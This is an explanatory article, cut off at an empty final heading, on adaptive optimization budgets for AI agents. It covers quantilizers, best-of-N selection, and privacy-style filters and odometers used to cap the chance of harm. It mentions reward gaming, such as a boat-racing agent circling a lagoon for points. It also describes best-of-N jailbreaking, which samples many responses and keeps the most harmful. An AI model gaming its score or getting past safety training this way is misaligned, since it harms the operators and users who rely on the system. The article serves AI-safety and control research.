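# Adaptive optimization budgets: tightening and loosening limits on AI systems as deployment evidence comes in

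## What an optimization budget limits, and why it might change during use

An optimization budget limits how far an AI system's choice of actions may depart from a trusted source of ordinary behaviour. It does not limit money or computing time. Such a limit is needed because a system that searches hard for the highest score on some measure tends to find actions that score well but that nobody wanted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) retells the case of an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game for reward. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. An agent that mostly copied ordinary players, and selected only a little among the things they do, would have circled in the lagoon about as rarely as they did. An optimization budget sets a numerical limit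 on how much of this selection is allowed.

### Base distribution, score and selection

The base distribution is the trusted source of actions. It is usually a model trained to imitate human work, and the system samples proposed actions from it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers, and the agent's base distribution is a model that imitates the company's engineers. One sample is roughly what some engineer would have typed. A score then ranks the proposals. The score might come from a second model that predicts whether a change will fix a fault, or from automated tests. Either way, it is an imperfect measure of what the company wants, and it probably leaves out some of the things that could go wrong.

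In a paper for a 2016 workshop, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitating a base distribution of actions and maximizing a score. Her quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples at random from what remains. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that the expected harm from a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most 10 times that from the base distribution. For the top 1%, it is at most 100 times. The bound holds because discarding nine tenths of the probability and rescaling the rest makes each remaining action ten times as likely.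 Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the general case, that a quantilizer picks any action with at most its base probability divided by q.

Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than sampling at random from the top. Suppose an operator wants expected cost to stay within 1/q times the base level for every possible cost, including costs nobody has thought of. If a strategy made even one action more than 1/q times likelier, a cost that fell on that action alone would break the limit. The strategy must therefore cap every action at 1/q times its base probability, and it does best by filling up the highest-scoring actions first, which is what a quantilizer does. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work,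 since ordinary training methods already include the idea of staying near a safe policy. The theorem matters when people can name a safe policy but know almost nothing about the costs.

Nobody can sort everything a language model might write, however, so GreaterWrong's short wiki entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. A related method that can be built is best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a simple and popular way to steer language models, and gives the exact probability that any particular output wins. Let F be the chance that a single base draw scores no higher than that output, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. The output wins with probability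 F^N − G^N. Since F − G is the output's base probability, and F^N − G^N is at most N(F − G), best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The same bound holds because an output can win only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability.

Both methods cap the density ratio, which is how many times as likely an action is under the optimized system as under the base distribution. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio measures selection in bits. A limit of b bits means the system can make no action more than 2^b times as likely, so 1 bit allows doubling and 3 bits allow a factor of 8. A quantilizer uses log2(1/q) bits. Best-of-N uses at most log2(N), and sometimes far less. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The better output's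 probability starts at one half, so it can at most double, and best-of-N never uses more than 1 bit however large N is.

Two systems under the same cap can choose actions that differ in average score. For example, a quantilizer that samples from the top eighth and best-of-8 both have a cap of 3 bits. When no two actions tie, the quantilizer's pick averages about the 94th percentile of base scores, while best-of-8's pick averages about the 89th and falls outside the top eighth roughly a third of the time. Operators accept this lower average because best-of-8 is a method they can actually run. They can also weaken the selection without changing n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that chooses among the n draws at random, with an adjustable preference for higher scores. Because the winner is still one of the n draws, the cap of log2(n) bits still holds.

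### Why a cap on the ratio is a cap on harm

Write P for the base distribution, Q for the optimized system and H for the set of harmful actions. A cap of b bits means that Q(a) ≤ 2^b · P(a) for every action a. Then:

Q(H) = the sum of Q(a) over all a in H

≤ the sum of 2^b · P(a) over all a in H

= 2^b · P(H).

The probability of harm from one decision is therefore at most 2^b times the base harm rate, which is the probability that a single draw from the base distribution causes the harm. The same bound holds if an action causes harm only some of the time, because each term is then multiplied by the chance that the action causes harm.

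The proof doesn't depend on the score, so it holds even if the score is careless or written by an adversary. It also covers harms that nobody listed in advance. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be safer than the base. At 3 bits, a harm that engineers cause once in fifty tries may become one that the agent causes eight times in fifty. Quantilizers also behave poorly, according to MIRI's announcement, where ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results.

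The bound is also a maximum, and a system's actual rate of harm may be well below it. If the score is unrelated to the harm, best-of-8 causes the harm exactly as often as the base does. The rate approaches eight times the base rate only if harmful actions tend to outscore the others. Attackers deliberately make harmful outputs score highest. Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers have used best-of-N to jailbreak language models, or get past their safety training, by drawing many responses and keeping the most harmful. With 10,000 draws, an output that appears once in a million tries turns up in about one in a hundred attacks.

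Much of the research on steering language models measures drift by KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the optimized system's own outputs. Beirami and colleagues proved that for best-of-N it is at most ln(N) − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.7 bits for N = 8. This average gives poor protection against rare harms, so an optimization budget has to limit the largest ratio instead. For example, an agent might wipe the company's data in one decision out of twenty and otherwise follow a base distribution in which wiping has a probability of one in a million. Wiping is then 50,000 times likelier than under the base distribution, but the KL divergence is only 0.7 bits, less than half the bound for best-of-8, because the agent behaves normally in the other nineteen decisions.

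### A worked example

In the server agent example, suppose the harm is a command that destroys customer data beyond recovery. The company believes that one action from the base distribution causes this harm with probability at most one in a million. The agent runs best-of-8, so its optimization budget is 3 bits, and each decision carries a probability of harm of at most 8 in a million. The company sets its tolerated harm, the total probability of harm it will accept over the whole deployment, at 1%.

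The probability that at least one decision does harm is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each decision. At 8 in a million apiece, 1,250 decisions use up the 1%. Weaker selection buys a longer deployment:

| Limit per decision | Best-of-N | Harm per decision, at most | Decisions within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 (no selection) | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| 1 bit | 2 | 2 in a million | 5,000 |
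| 2 bits | 4 | 4 in a million | 2,500 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 8 in a million | 1,250 |
| 6 bits | 64 | 64 in a million | 156 |

The company can combine the rows. For example, it could run 625 decisions at 3 bits, which use half of the tolerated harm, and then 2,500 decisions at 1 bit, which use the other half. This calculation assumes that the one-in-a-million figure holds at every decision, whatever the agent did before. It doesn't cover harm that the agent causes through a series of individually harmless steps, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

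### Why the first limit is a guess

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describe the difficulty using three quantities: c, the expected error of the score under the trusted distribution; f, the fraction of that distribution the quantilizer keeps; and r, the risk an operator can accept. In the worst case all of the error is in the kept part, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f, and the operator should set f to c/r. They then ask where trusted distributions come from, how to estimate c, and how to choose r. In the server example, c corresponds to one in a million, f to one eighth and r to 8 in a million. The company has measured none of these, and it chose f and r to fit what it believes about c.

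If that belief is wrong, the calculated risk is wrong by the same factor. If the true base harm rate is one in 100,000, the 1,250 decisions have up to a 10% chance of destroying customer data, and the company finds out only if the data is destroyed. If the true rate is one in ten million, the chance is at most 0.1%, and the company could have run ten times as many decisions within the same risk limit, or used about 6.3 bits of selection instead of 3. Testing can't practically settle the rate before launch, because checking a rate of one in a million takes millions of draws.

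The amount of selection that the task needs is just as uncertain. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score deliberately differed from the real goal. In one of them, Hopper, a one-legged robot had to travel forward, but the score only rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained purely on the score leaned until it fell over. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 runs by hand as the base. Quantilizers that kept the top 50%, 25% or 10% of runs (up to 3.3 bits of selection) did little better than plain imitation, while the one that kept the top 1% (6.6 bits) did much better. In the other two tasks, a car that had to climb a hill and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, though in all three they beat the agent trained purely on the score. These are toy tasks with five training runs per setting, and the cap held only approximately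 because the quantilizers were neural networks that copied the selected runs. Still, nobody could have predicted the right setting from the task descriptions. Everitt and colleagues conclude from theory that quantilization can make an agent more robust when high-reward states greatly outnumber the states where the reward signal is wrong, a proportion that operators rarely know at launch.

The gains and risks of loosening also grow at different speeds. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if base scores have tails no fatter than a bell curve's, the average score can rise by no more than the square root of twice the KL divergence, measured in standard deviations. Going from best-of-8 to best-of-64 raises that ceiling from about 1.6 to 2.5 standard deviations, but it raises the ceiling on harm eightfold. Even then, a higher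 score may not mean better results. Mroueh recounts experiments in which Gao and colleagues optimized language models against a learned score and checked the results against a separate "gold" standard. Past a certain amount of drift, the gold result got worse as optimization went on.

So a limit that stays fixed for a whole deployment commits the operator to two guesses made when the evidence was thinnest. Too tight a limit wastes the system: the company has paid for an agent and gets a slightly unreliable imitation of its own engineers. Too loose a limit does harm, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that the failure need not announce itself. Turning the knob seems to improve performance while risk builds, "until (possibly sudden) failure". Evidence from use ought to help, which is the case for letting the limit change. But an operator who changes it has several decisions to make, and each depends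 on the ones before it:

1. How to count. The company can add up the harm probability of each decision, as above, or multiply density ratios over a whole run. It also needs a count that stays valid when it sets each new limit after seeing earlier results, which is the job of filters (rules that stop the process before it exceeds a preset total) and odometers (running bounds on what it has spent).
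2. What to estimate. The base harm rate is the obvious candidate, but the records come from the agent under selection, and the two rates can differ by a factor of up to 2^b.
3. Whether the record can bear on the harm at all. If the base harm rate were really ten times what the company believes, and the score favoured the harm as strongly as the cap permits, 1,250 decisions at 3 bits would still pass without incident about nine times in ten.
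4. When to loosen, by how much, and on evidence of what kind.
5. When to tighten, and whether to wait for a harm before doing it. With data that nobody can restore, waiting for the harm means waiting too long.

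## Keeping count when each step's limit depends on earlier results

If the server company decides before launch to run 625 decisions at 3 bits and then 2,500 at 1 bit, it can get a correct total by simple addition. If it instead chooses the second limit after seeing the first 625 results, that limit depends on the same random events that the total is supposed to cover, and a formula derived for a schedule fixed in advance may no longer hold. Researchers in differential privacy, a branch of computer science that protects individuals in databases, have studied this problem since 2016. They also bound the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities, so much of their arithmetic can carry over to a limit on harm.

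### Differential privacy and privacy loss

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease. Someone who already knows the diagnosis of every patient but one can subtract and learn the last. To prevent this, the hospital adds random noise to the count, so that the published number would have been nearly as likely with that patient's record changed. Differential privacy makes "nearly as likely" exact. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

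P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.105. δ is a small extra probability, often one in a million or less, that allows for rare outputs where the factor is larger. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure.

The privacy loss of an output is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under x to its probability under x′. A positive loss is evidence for x, and a negative loss is evidence for x′. Under a pure guarantee, the loss always lies between −ε and ε. Bits of selection measure the same kind of quantity in different units (1 bit is about 0.69 on this scale), but a cap on selection limits the ratio only from above. When a procedure has several steps, their probabilities multiply, so their losses add.

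Randomized response is the simplest private procedure. It answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and falsely otherwise. At ε = 0.1, the answer is true 52.5% of the time, and each answer has a loss of either +0.1 or −0.1. Randomized response is also the worst case, because Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved that anyone can imitate any pure ε-private procedure by processing the output of a randomized response with the same ε. At worst, then, the total loss over many steps is like a random walk that moves up or down by ε at each step and drifts slowly upwards.

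### Two ways of adding up

Basic composition sums the ε values of all the steps, and separately their δ values, to get the guarantee for the whole sequence. A hundred steps at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10. This bound is correct but pessimistic, because the loss reaches 10 only if all hundred answers are truthful, which has a probability of about one in 10^28. After a hundred steps, the loss is typically near 0.5, give or take 1.

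Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, uses this cancellation. It accepts a small probability δ that the bound fails, and in return the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. In its modern form, for steps with pure guarantees ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the total is

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σεᵢ²) + Σ εᵢ(e^εᵢ − 1)/(e^εᵢ + 1).

The first term allows for chance variation, and the second is the average drift, which is almost exactly ½Σεᵢ² for small steps. For a hundred steps with εᵢ = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 0.5, for a total of about 5.8. One person's record can then change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 316, compared with 22,000 under basic composition.

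Plain summing is sometimes a better choice than advanced composition. The total loss over ten steps at 0.1 can never exceed 1, yet the advanced composition formula gives 1.7 because it allows for more bad luck than ten steps can produce. At this step size and δ, plain summing gives the lower total for runs shorter than about 31 steps.

### Costs that depend on results

Both theorems let an analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but she must fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, pointed out that people had generally overlooked this condition. They compared two short programs. One asks exactly k questions and adds noise to each answer, and the theorems cover it. The other keeps asking until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold. Nobody can say beforehand how private the second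 program is, since it might run for a very long time. Rogers and colleagues asked whether an analyst can use the formula for k rounds if that program happens to stop after k rounds.

To answer this, they defined a game with an adversary and a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1. In each round, the adversary uses everything she has seen so far to choose two databases that differ in one record, a privacy limit (εᵢ, δᵢ), and any procedure that satisfies that limit. The game runs the procedure on one database if b is 0 and on the other if b is 1, then gives her the output. Her total privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of everything she saw when b is 0 and its probability when b is 1. She can stop early by setting all later limits to zero, so the nominal number of rounds can be arbitrarily large.

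If a guarantee on the count holds against every adversary, it also holds for an honest operator who loosens limits after good results and tightens them after bad ones, so no one has to model how the operator decides.

No fixed number can bound the total loss in this game, since the costs are themselves random. Rogers and colleagues proposed two objects instead:

- A filter takes a total (ε, δ) that the operator fixes at the start. Before each step it reads all the costs so far, including the cost of the proposed step, and returns either "continue" or "halt". It is valid if, for every adversary, the probability that the loss exceeds ε while the filter still returns "continue" is at most δ.
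- An odometer takes only δ. After each step it turns the costs so far into a number. It is valid if, for every adversary, the probability that the loss exceeds that number is at most δ. Because stopping is one of the adversary's options, the reading has to hold at whatever moment she chooses to stop.

Adding up the εᵢ works even when each step's limit depends on earlier results. If every step has a pure guarantee (δ = 0), the loss at step i is at most εᵢ whatever happened before, so the total loss is at most the sum of the realized εᵢ on every possible path, whenever the operator stops. Steps with a nonzero δ also need a separate sum of the δᵢ, with its own limit. An operator who keeps these sums can therefore change the limit as often as he likes, for any reason.

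### Why the advanced formula fails as an odometer

Putting realized costs into the advanced formula doesn't give a valid odometer. The formula guarantees only that the walk will be below a certain curve with probability 1 − δ at one moment chosen in advance. An adversary can watch the walk and stop as soon as it rises above the curve.

Rogers and colleagues built this adversary. She runs randomized response with the same small ε every round and keeps a running total of her losses. The first time the total exceeds the drift by a set multiple of ε√(t · ln(ln(n)/δ)), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the size of the database, she sets every later ε to zero. To show that she succeeds often enough, they looked at the total only at checkpoints, each many times later than the one before. Most of the random variation in the total at each checkpoint comes from the rounds since the previous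 one, so each checkpoint is a nearly independent chance to exceed the threshold. The number of checkpoints that fit in n rounds is proportional to ln(n), and the chances add up. If the total had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at any single checkpoint, it would have about a 40% chance of exceeding it at one or more of ten independent checkpoints.

Every valid odometer therefore has to allow more for luck than the advanced formula does, with ln(1/δ) in the luck term becoming something like ln(ln(n)/δ). Rogers and colleagues also constructed an odometer that comes close to this limit. Its reading is worse than the advanced formula's by a factor that grows no faster than √(ln ln n), which is about 1.6 for a database of a million records. For the same database, with δ at one in a million, the change raises the luck term by only about 9%, leaving constants aside. They note that the gap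 disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it usually is in privacy work.

A filter avoids this penalty because it has to bound the walk at only one height, whereas an odometer has to bound it along a whole curve, which starts low and can be crossed early or late. The filter lets the walk continue only until the budget used reaches a level fixed at the start, so the adversary has limited time to get the walk to that height. Watching the walk helps her little, because a fair random walk that touches a given height is as likely to end above it as below it. The chance of ever touching that height is therefore at most about twice the chance of ending there or higher.

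The 2016 filter matched the advanced formula only up to large constants. For a hundred steps at ε = 0.1 each, with δ at one in a million, the filter requires a total ε of about 8.7, compared with 5.8 under the advanced formula. With a million records, the 2016 odometer gives about 11.1, which is more than the plain sum of 10.

### Measuring time by the sum of squares

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed almost all of that waste. Their filter lets the operator continue as long as

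√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σεᵢ²) + ½Σεᵢ² ≤ ε,

where the sums include the step about to run, and where a separate tally halts the process if the δᵢ of the steps exceed their own limit. This is the advanced formula with a very slightly larger drift term. For the hundred steps the two agree to three decimal places. So the tempting shortcut of using realized costs in the advanced formula turns out to be sound for a filter, even though it is unsound for an odometer.

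The main idea is to measure time by V = Σεᵢ², called intrinsic time, instead of by the number of steps. A step of size ε adds at most about ε² to the variance of the walk, so V measures how far chance could have moved the loss, however many steps it took. One step at 0.2 adds as much to V as four steps at 0.1.

The proof shows where the fixed total matters. Give each step a cost ρᵢ = εᵢ²/2, and for any number λ greater than 1 consider

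Mₙ = exp((λ − 1) · (loss after n steps − λ · Σρᵢ)).

This quantity starts at 1, and its expected value never rises, whatever costs the adversary chooses, because each step's term λρᵢ more than offsets the growth that the step can cause. The optional stopping theorem then implies that no stopping rule based on past results can bring the expected value above 1. The filter guarantees that Σρᵢ is at most some fixed ρ when the process stops, so the proof can replace the random sum with ρ, which leaves a bound on the loss alone. This replacement is possible only because ρ is fixed beforehand.

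Suppose an operator fixes a total of 5.8 and a δ of one in a million. Solving the formula gives a V of about 1.014. If he keeps the same step size throughout, he can run this many steps:

| ε per step | Steps under the filter | Steps under plain summing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 405 | 116 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 29 |

Halving the size of each step allows four times as many steps under the filter, but only twice as many under summing. When steps are large, summing allows more of them than the filter does.

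The operator can change the step size mid-run in response to results. Suppose he has run 60 steps at 0.1, which uses 0.6 of the V. He can then raise ε to 0.2 and run 10 more steps, or lower it to 0.05 and run 165 more. Either way, the guarantee for the whole run is still a total of 5.8 with a δ of one in a million. Whitehouse and colleagues give the same two reasons for wanting this freedom. An analyst who learns that she needs only one more computation can use everything left on it, and one who is struggling can take smaller steps and keep going.

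### Odometers that can be used

Whitehouse and colleagues also give three odometers, all of which depend on V. Each has a setting that the operator has to fix before the run:

- The filter odometer is a straight line in V. It equals the filter's formula at one value of V chosen in advance, and lies above it everywhere else.
- The mixture odometer is never quite as tight as the filter, but it stays fairly close over a wide range.
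- The stitched odometer grows most slowly in the long run. Its luck term is proportional to √(V ln ln V), which matches a classical law about how far random walks stray. It gives no finite reading until V passes a chosen starting value.

None of them depends on the size of a database, which matters because an optimization budget has no database. The table below gives the readings for steps of 0.1 and a δ of one in a million. The filter column gives the total an operator would have had to fix beforehand to be allowed that many steps. The filter odometer is tuned to 100 steps, the mixture odometer has its parameter γ set to 0.05, and the stitched odometer starts at V = 0.01.

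| Steps | Plain sum | Filter | Filter odometer | Mixture odometer | Stitched odometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 31 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 400 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 24.5 |

At a hundred steps, the mixture odometer's reading is 0.4 higher, or about 7%, than the bound for a total fixed in advance. Where every step has a pure guarantee, the operator can report the plain sum whenever it is lower than the odometer's reading, because the plain sum always holds. He can run all three odometers and report the lowest reading at the end only if he also triples δ, since each odometer has its own chance of being wrong.

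These odometers need a stronger assumption than the filter does. For steps with a nonzero δ, the probability that the loss itself exceeds εᵢ must be at most δᵢ. Ordinary differential privacy doesn't guarantee that, and the general conversion from the ordinary definition to this one doubles ε. Whitehouse and colleagues conjecture that their odometers would fail under the ordinary definition. With pure guarantees, the loss can never exceed εᵢ, so the two definitions coincide.

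### Exact accounting and where it breaks

The advanced formula is also only an upper bound. For the hundred steps at 0.1, a bell-curve approximation puts the true total at about 4.9, where the formula gives 5.8. When the limits are fixed in advance, software can close this gap by representing each step by its privacy loss distribution, which lists every possible loss and its probability, and combining the distributions numerically. The natural filter applies the same method when limits depend on earlier results. It combines the distributions of the steps actually taken and halts before the combination exceeds the budget, but two groups independently showed in 2026 that it isn't valid in general.

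Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, explain the failure with a Bellman equation, the kind of recursive equation that economists and engineers use to plan a sequence of decisions. Write L ⊕ L′ for the combined loss distribution of two steps. The worst-case cost of any rule that decides which steps to allow is then

cost(rule) = sup over allowed first steps L of [ L ⊕ cost(rule after L) ].

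Here "sup" means the least bad value that is at least as bad as every option. In words, the worst case is the worst first step combined with the worst case of everything that can follow it.

Suppose an adversary must take step A and then, after seeing its result, chooses between A and B. Her worst case is A ⊕ sup{A, B}, which can exceed the budget even when A ⊕ A and A ⊕ B each fit. The natural filter checks only those two sequences, so it can let her exceed the budget.

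An adversary can gain by choosing each step in light of earlier results only if neither available step is worse than the other in every respect. One step might give a strong clue on rare occasions, while the other gives a weak clue every time. Which helps her more depends on the clue she already holds, so she can do better by choosing each time than by always taking the same one. When each step's limit is a single number such as ε, one limit is always at least as large as the other. She then gains nothing by choosing, and the limits can still be summed.

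In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion by comparing curves that show, for each step, the lowest rate of missed detections an observer can achieve at each rate of false alarms. The natural filter can fail when two of these curves cross. Their counterexample uses subsampled Gaussian mechanisms, the standard tool of private machine learning, which add bell-curve noise to statistics from a random sample of the data. After one step of moderate strength, the adversary chooses between two further steps of equal strength and a pair with one very weak step and one very strong one. Both plans pass the filter, but choosing between them based on the first result exceeds the budget.

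Regehr and colleagues then show when exact accounting is free, meaning that a filter's stated budget bounds the privacy loss of the whole interaction. Apart from some degenerate procedures that nobody uses, the natural filter is free for every possible budget only if all steps and combinations of steps can be put in a single order from weaker to stronger. Gaussian noise meets this condition because any combination of Gaussian steps behaves like one larger Gaussian step. Most other families don't. Pure ε-private steps can be ranked individually by ε, but their combinations can't always be ranked, so the natural filter is free for two such steps but can fail for three. For steps with both an ε and a δ, it can fail with two.

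Regehr and colleagues limit how badly a natural filter can fail when steps are symmetric, meaning equally hard to tell apart in both directions. They prove that a filter with budget (ε, δ) over at most k steps still gives a guarantee of (χ(ε + 1), χδ), where χ is of the order of (ln k + ln(1 + 1/ε)) · ln(1/δ). They call this polylogarithmic loss mild, which is true for theory, but it's large as an operating margin. With a thousand steps and δ at one in a million, ln k · ln(1/δ) alone is about 95, before multiplying by an unknown constant. This is an upper limit, and the real loss may be much smaller, but nobody has shown that yet.

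The two groups' general theorems differ in scope. Regehr and colleagues reported an error in the proof of a similar ordering result by Tran and colleagues, who had assumed that some step's losses were unbounded. They said that assuming a continuous range of losses could repair the argument. The current version of *f-Differential Privacy Filters* credits Regehr with finding the gap and revises the proof. The proof now assumes that at least one step has a smoothly bending curve, and that two combinations have curves that cross at different slopes. These assumptions generally exclude procedures with discrete noise, which the theorem of Regehr and colleagues covers. The error did not affect the counterexamples, so both papers still support the finding that the natural filter can fail.

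Regehr and colleagues also propose a fix, which they call a residue filter. It tracks the remaining budget, and after each step it picks a new remaining budget such that the step and the new budget together fit within the old one. Any filter that follows this rule is valid, and filters based on simple sums are special cases.

When the budget is expressed as an amount of Gaussian noise, the residue filter allows more steps than the older Gaussian filter. The older filter replaces each step with a Gaussian step at least as revealing and subtracts that from the budget, so a pure ε-private step uses about (π/2)ε². The residue filter finds the largest Gaussian remainder that fits alongside the actual step, which reduces the amount used to about ε². At ε = 0.1, that is 0.0100 per step instead of 0.0157. On average, the operator gets about π/2, or 1.57, times as many steps, as many as if each step's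 budget use had been fixed in advance.

This result is asymptotic, for small steps and a large budget. The theorem's error term can be as large as 4ε² divided by the square of the remaining budget. Once the remaining budget falls below 2, that term can exceed the amount the step uses, and the theorem no longer guarantees any saving. Even then, the residue filter always leaves at least as much budget as the older filter.

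Tran and colleagues instead proved a central limit theorem for the adaptive case. Under certain conditions, the total loss is close to a bell curve even when each step depends on earlier results. They used the theorem to build an approximate filter for subsampled Gaussian steps. In ten billion simulated runs with a sampling rate of 10%, the approximation understated the loss. It becomes accurate only at very low or very high sampling rates. A count that is too low is of little use to an operator who is tracking how close he is to a harm he can't undo.

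### Choosing between a filter and an odometer

If the operator can set a total before he starts, he should use a filter. The server company can do this because it has set its tolerated harm at 1% for the whole deployment. It can then change the limit as often as it likes, with almost no loss compared with a fixed schedule. It should use the plain sum for a few large steps and the formula of Whitehouse and colleagues for many small ones. It should count each step at its stated cap, unless it uses a residue filter or has checked that its steps can be ranked.

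An odometer suits an operator who can't set a total budget in advance, perhaps because nobody knows how long the deployment will last or how valuable it will be. It shows how much of the budget he has used so far, and he can rely on that reading whenever he stops. It doesn't set a limit, so someone still has to decide how much is too much.

An operator should not raise a filter's total after it halts, because the new total would depend on the results, and the filter's guarantee doesn't cover that. If he must go on, he can open a second filter with its own total and its own δ, and add both to the account. This is safe but gives a higher combined total. Two filters that each allow a hundred steps at 0.1 add up to 11.5, with a δ of two in a million. A single filter planned for two hundred steps would have needed 8.4, and a mixture odometer running from the start would have read 9.0. An operator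 who suspects he will want to extend the run should therefore start the odometer on the first day.

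## Turning the count into a limit on harm

Filters and odometers limit how strongly a series of outputs can favour one of two databases over the other. To turn them into limits on harm, an operator can replace the two databases with two systems, the optimized agent and the base distribution working in its place, and look only at the set H of harmful outcomes. The definition of differential privacy then becomes

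Q(H) ≤ e^ε · P(H) + δ,

where Q(H) is the probability of harm under the optimized agent and P(H) is its probability under the base distribution. A cap of b bits gives exactly this inequality, with ε = b · ln 2 and δ = 0.

Unlike differential privacy, an optimization budget needs the inequality in only one direction, because it's fine for the agent to avoid a harm that engineers sometimes cause. An optimization budget can also be useful with a larger ε. An ε of 4.6 gives a patient weak privacy protection, because one record can make an output up to 100 times as likely. But if a harm has a base probability of one in 10,000, the same ε keeps its probability at or below 1%.

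A brief search for published work that applies filters or odometers to optimization found only papers on privacy. The nearest case is an experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which set a fixed limit on a language model's total KL divergence in each conversation. The two accounts below have no published source. They apply the privacy arithmetic to optimization, and the proofs are short enough to check by hand.

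### The whole-run account

Suppose a run is everything that happens from the agent's first decision to its last, including the world's responses. The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each action given the history so far, and the probability of each response given the history and the action. If the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, the response factors are the same for the agent and the base distribution, and they cancel in the ratio:

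Q(run) / P(run) = product over t of Q(a_t | history) / P(a_t | history) ≤ 2^(b₁ + b₂ + … ).

Here b_t is the cap in force at decision t. If a filter guarantees that the bits never add up to more than B, no run is more than 2^B times as likely under the agent as under the base distribution. Adding up the harmful runs gives

Q(H) ≤ 2^B · P(H).

The operator can choose each b_t after seeing everything that has happened so far, because the inequality holds for every run separately. This is the one-sided version of Rogers and colleagues' result that summing the privacy parameters actually used gives a valid filter.

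In the server example, a base run makes 100 decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, so the whole run has about a one-in-10,000 chance of harm. If the company tolerates a 1% chance, the agent can make harm at most 100 times as likely, which limits it to log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, of optimization over the entire run. The company could use best-of-8 on two decisions and plain imitation on the other 98, or best-of-2 on six and imitation on the rest. If it spread the bits evenly with a quantilizer, it could discard only the lowest-scoring 4.5% of options at each decision, and the agent would be hard to tell apart from an imitator.

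Using the bits adaptively helps here because most decisions in a run hardly matter. The company can save its bits until an outage and then use 3 of them to choose a repair. Or it can use them all at once by drafting 100 complete runs on a copy of the servers and carrying out the best one. Carey does something similar for games and simulated robots by treating a whole policy as a single action. Choosing among complete runs only works when the company can rehearse them without consequences.

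Because H can be any property of the run, the whole-run account covers a harm that the agent assembles from many steps that are harmless on their own, which the simple sum in the first worked example could not. The company needs only one number, the probability that a complete base run ends in harm, but it has to measure that number under the conditions the agent will face. If staff check the agent's changes less carefully than they check an engineer's, the response factors no longer cancel, and the base figure has to come from runs with the same light checking.

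### The per-decision account

The alternative is to add up probabilities of harm instead of bits. Let h_t be an upper bound on the probability that one draw from the base distribution at decision t would cause the harm, given everything that has happened so far. If the cap is b_t bits, the agent's probability of causing the harm at that decision is at most 2^(b_t) · h_t. The company adds this amount to a running total before the decision, and stops if the total would exceed the tolerated harm, τ.

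The proof takes three steps:

1. The probability of harm over the deployment is the sum, over all decisions, of the probability that the first harm happens at that decision.
2. Given the history, each of those probabilities is at most the charge for that decision. So the probability of harm is at most the average, over all the ways the deployment could go, of the total charged.
3. The stopping rule keeps the total at or below τ in every one of those cases, so the average is at most τ as well.

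The proof lets the company choose b_t and h_t as it goes, as long as it settles each one before the decision it applies to. Expected values add even when the quantities depend on each other, so the bound needs no δ and no correction for looking at results along the way.

Suppose the company has run 625 decisions at 3 bits and used 5,000 of its 10,000 millionths. The next job is to move a database that has no recent backup, and the company judges that an engineer would destroy data there once in 10,000 actions. At 3 bits each action uses 800 millionths, so the agent can take six. At 0 bits each uses 100, so it can take fifty. The company can choose the number of bits on the day, and the 1% limit still holds.

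After 625 decisions without harm, the company has still used half of its 1% limit. If it restarts the count at zero whenever the count reaches the limit, each round has its own 1%, and ten rounds can bring the probability of harm to about 9.6%. Running with no preset total is not much better, because the probability of harm is then at most the average final total over every way the deployment could have gone, and the company sees only one of them.

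### Why the two accounts differ so much

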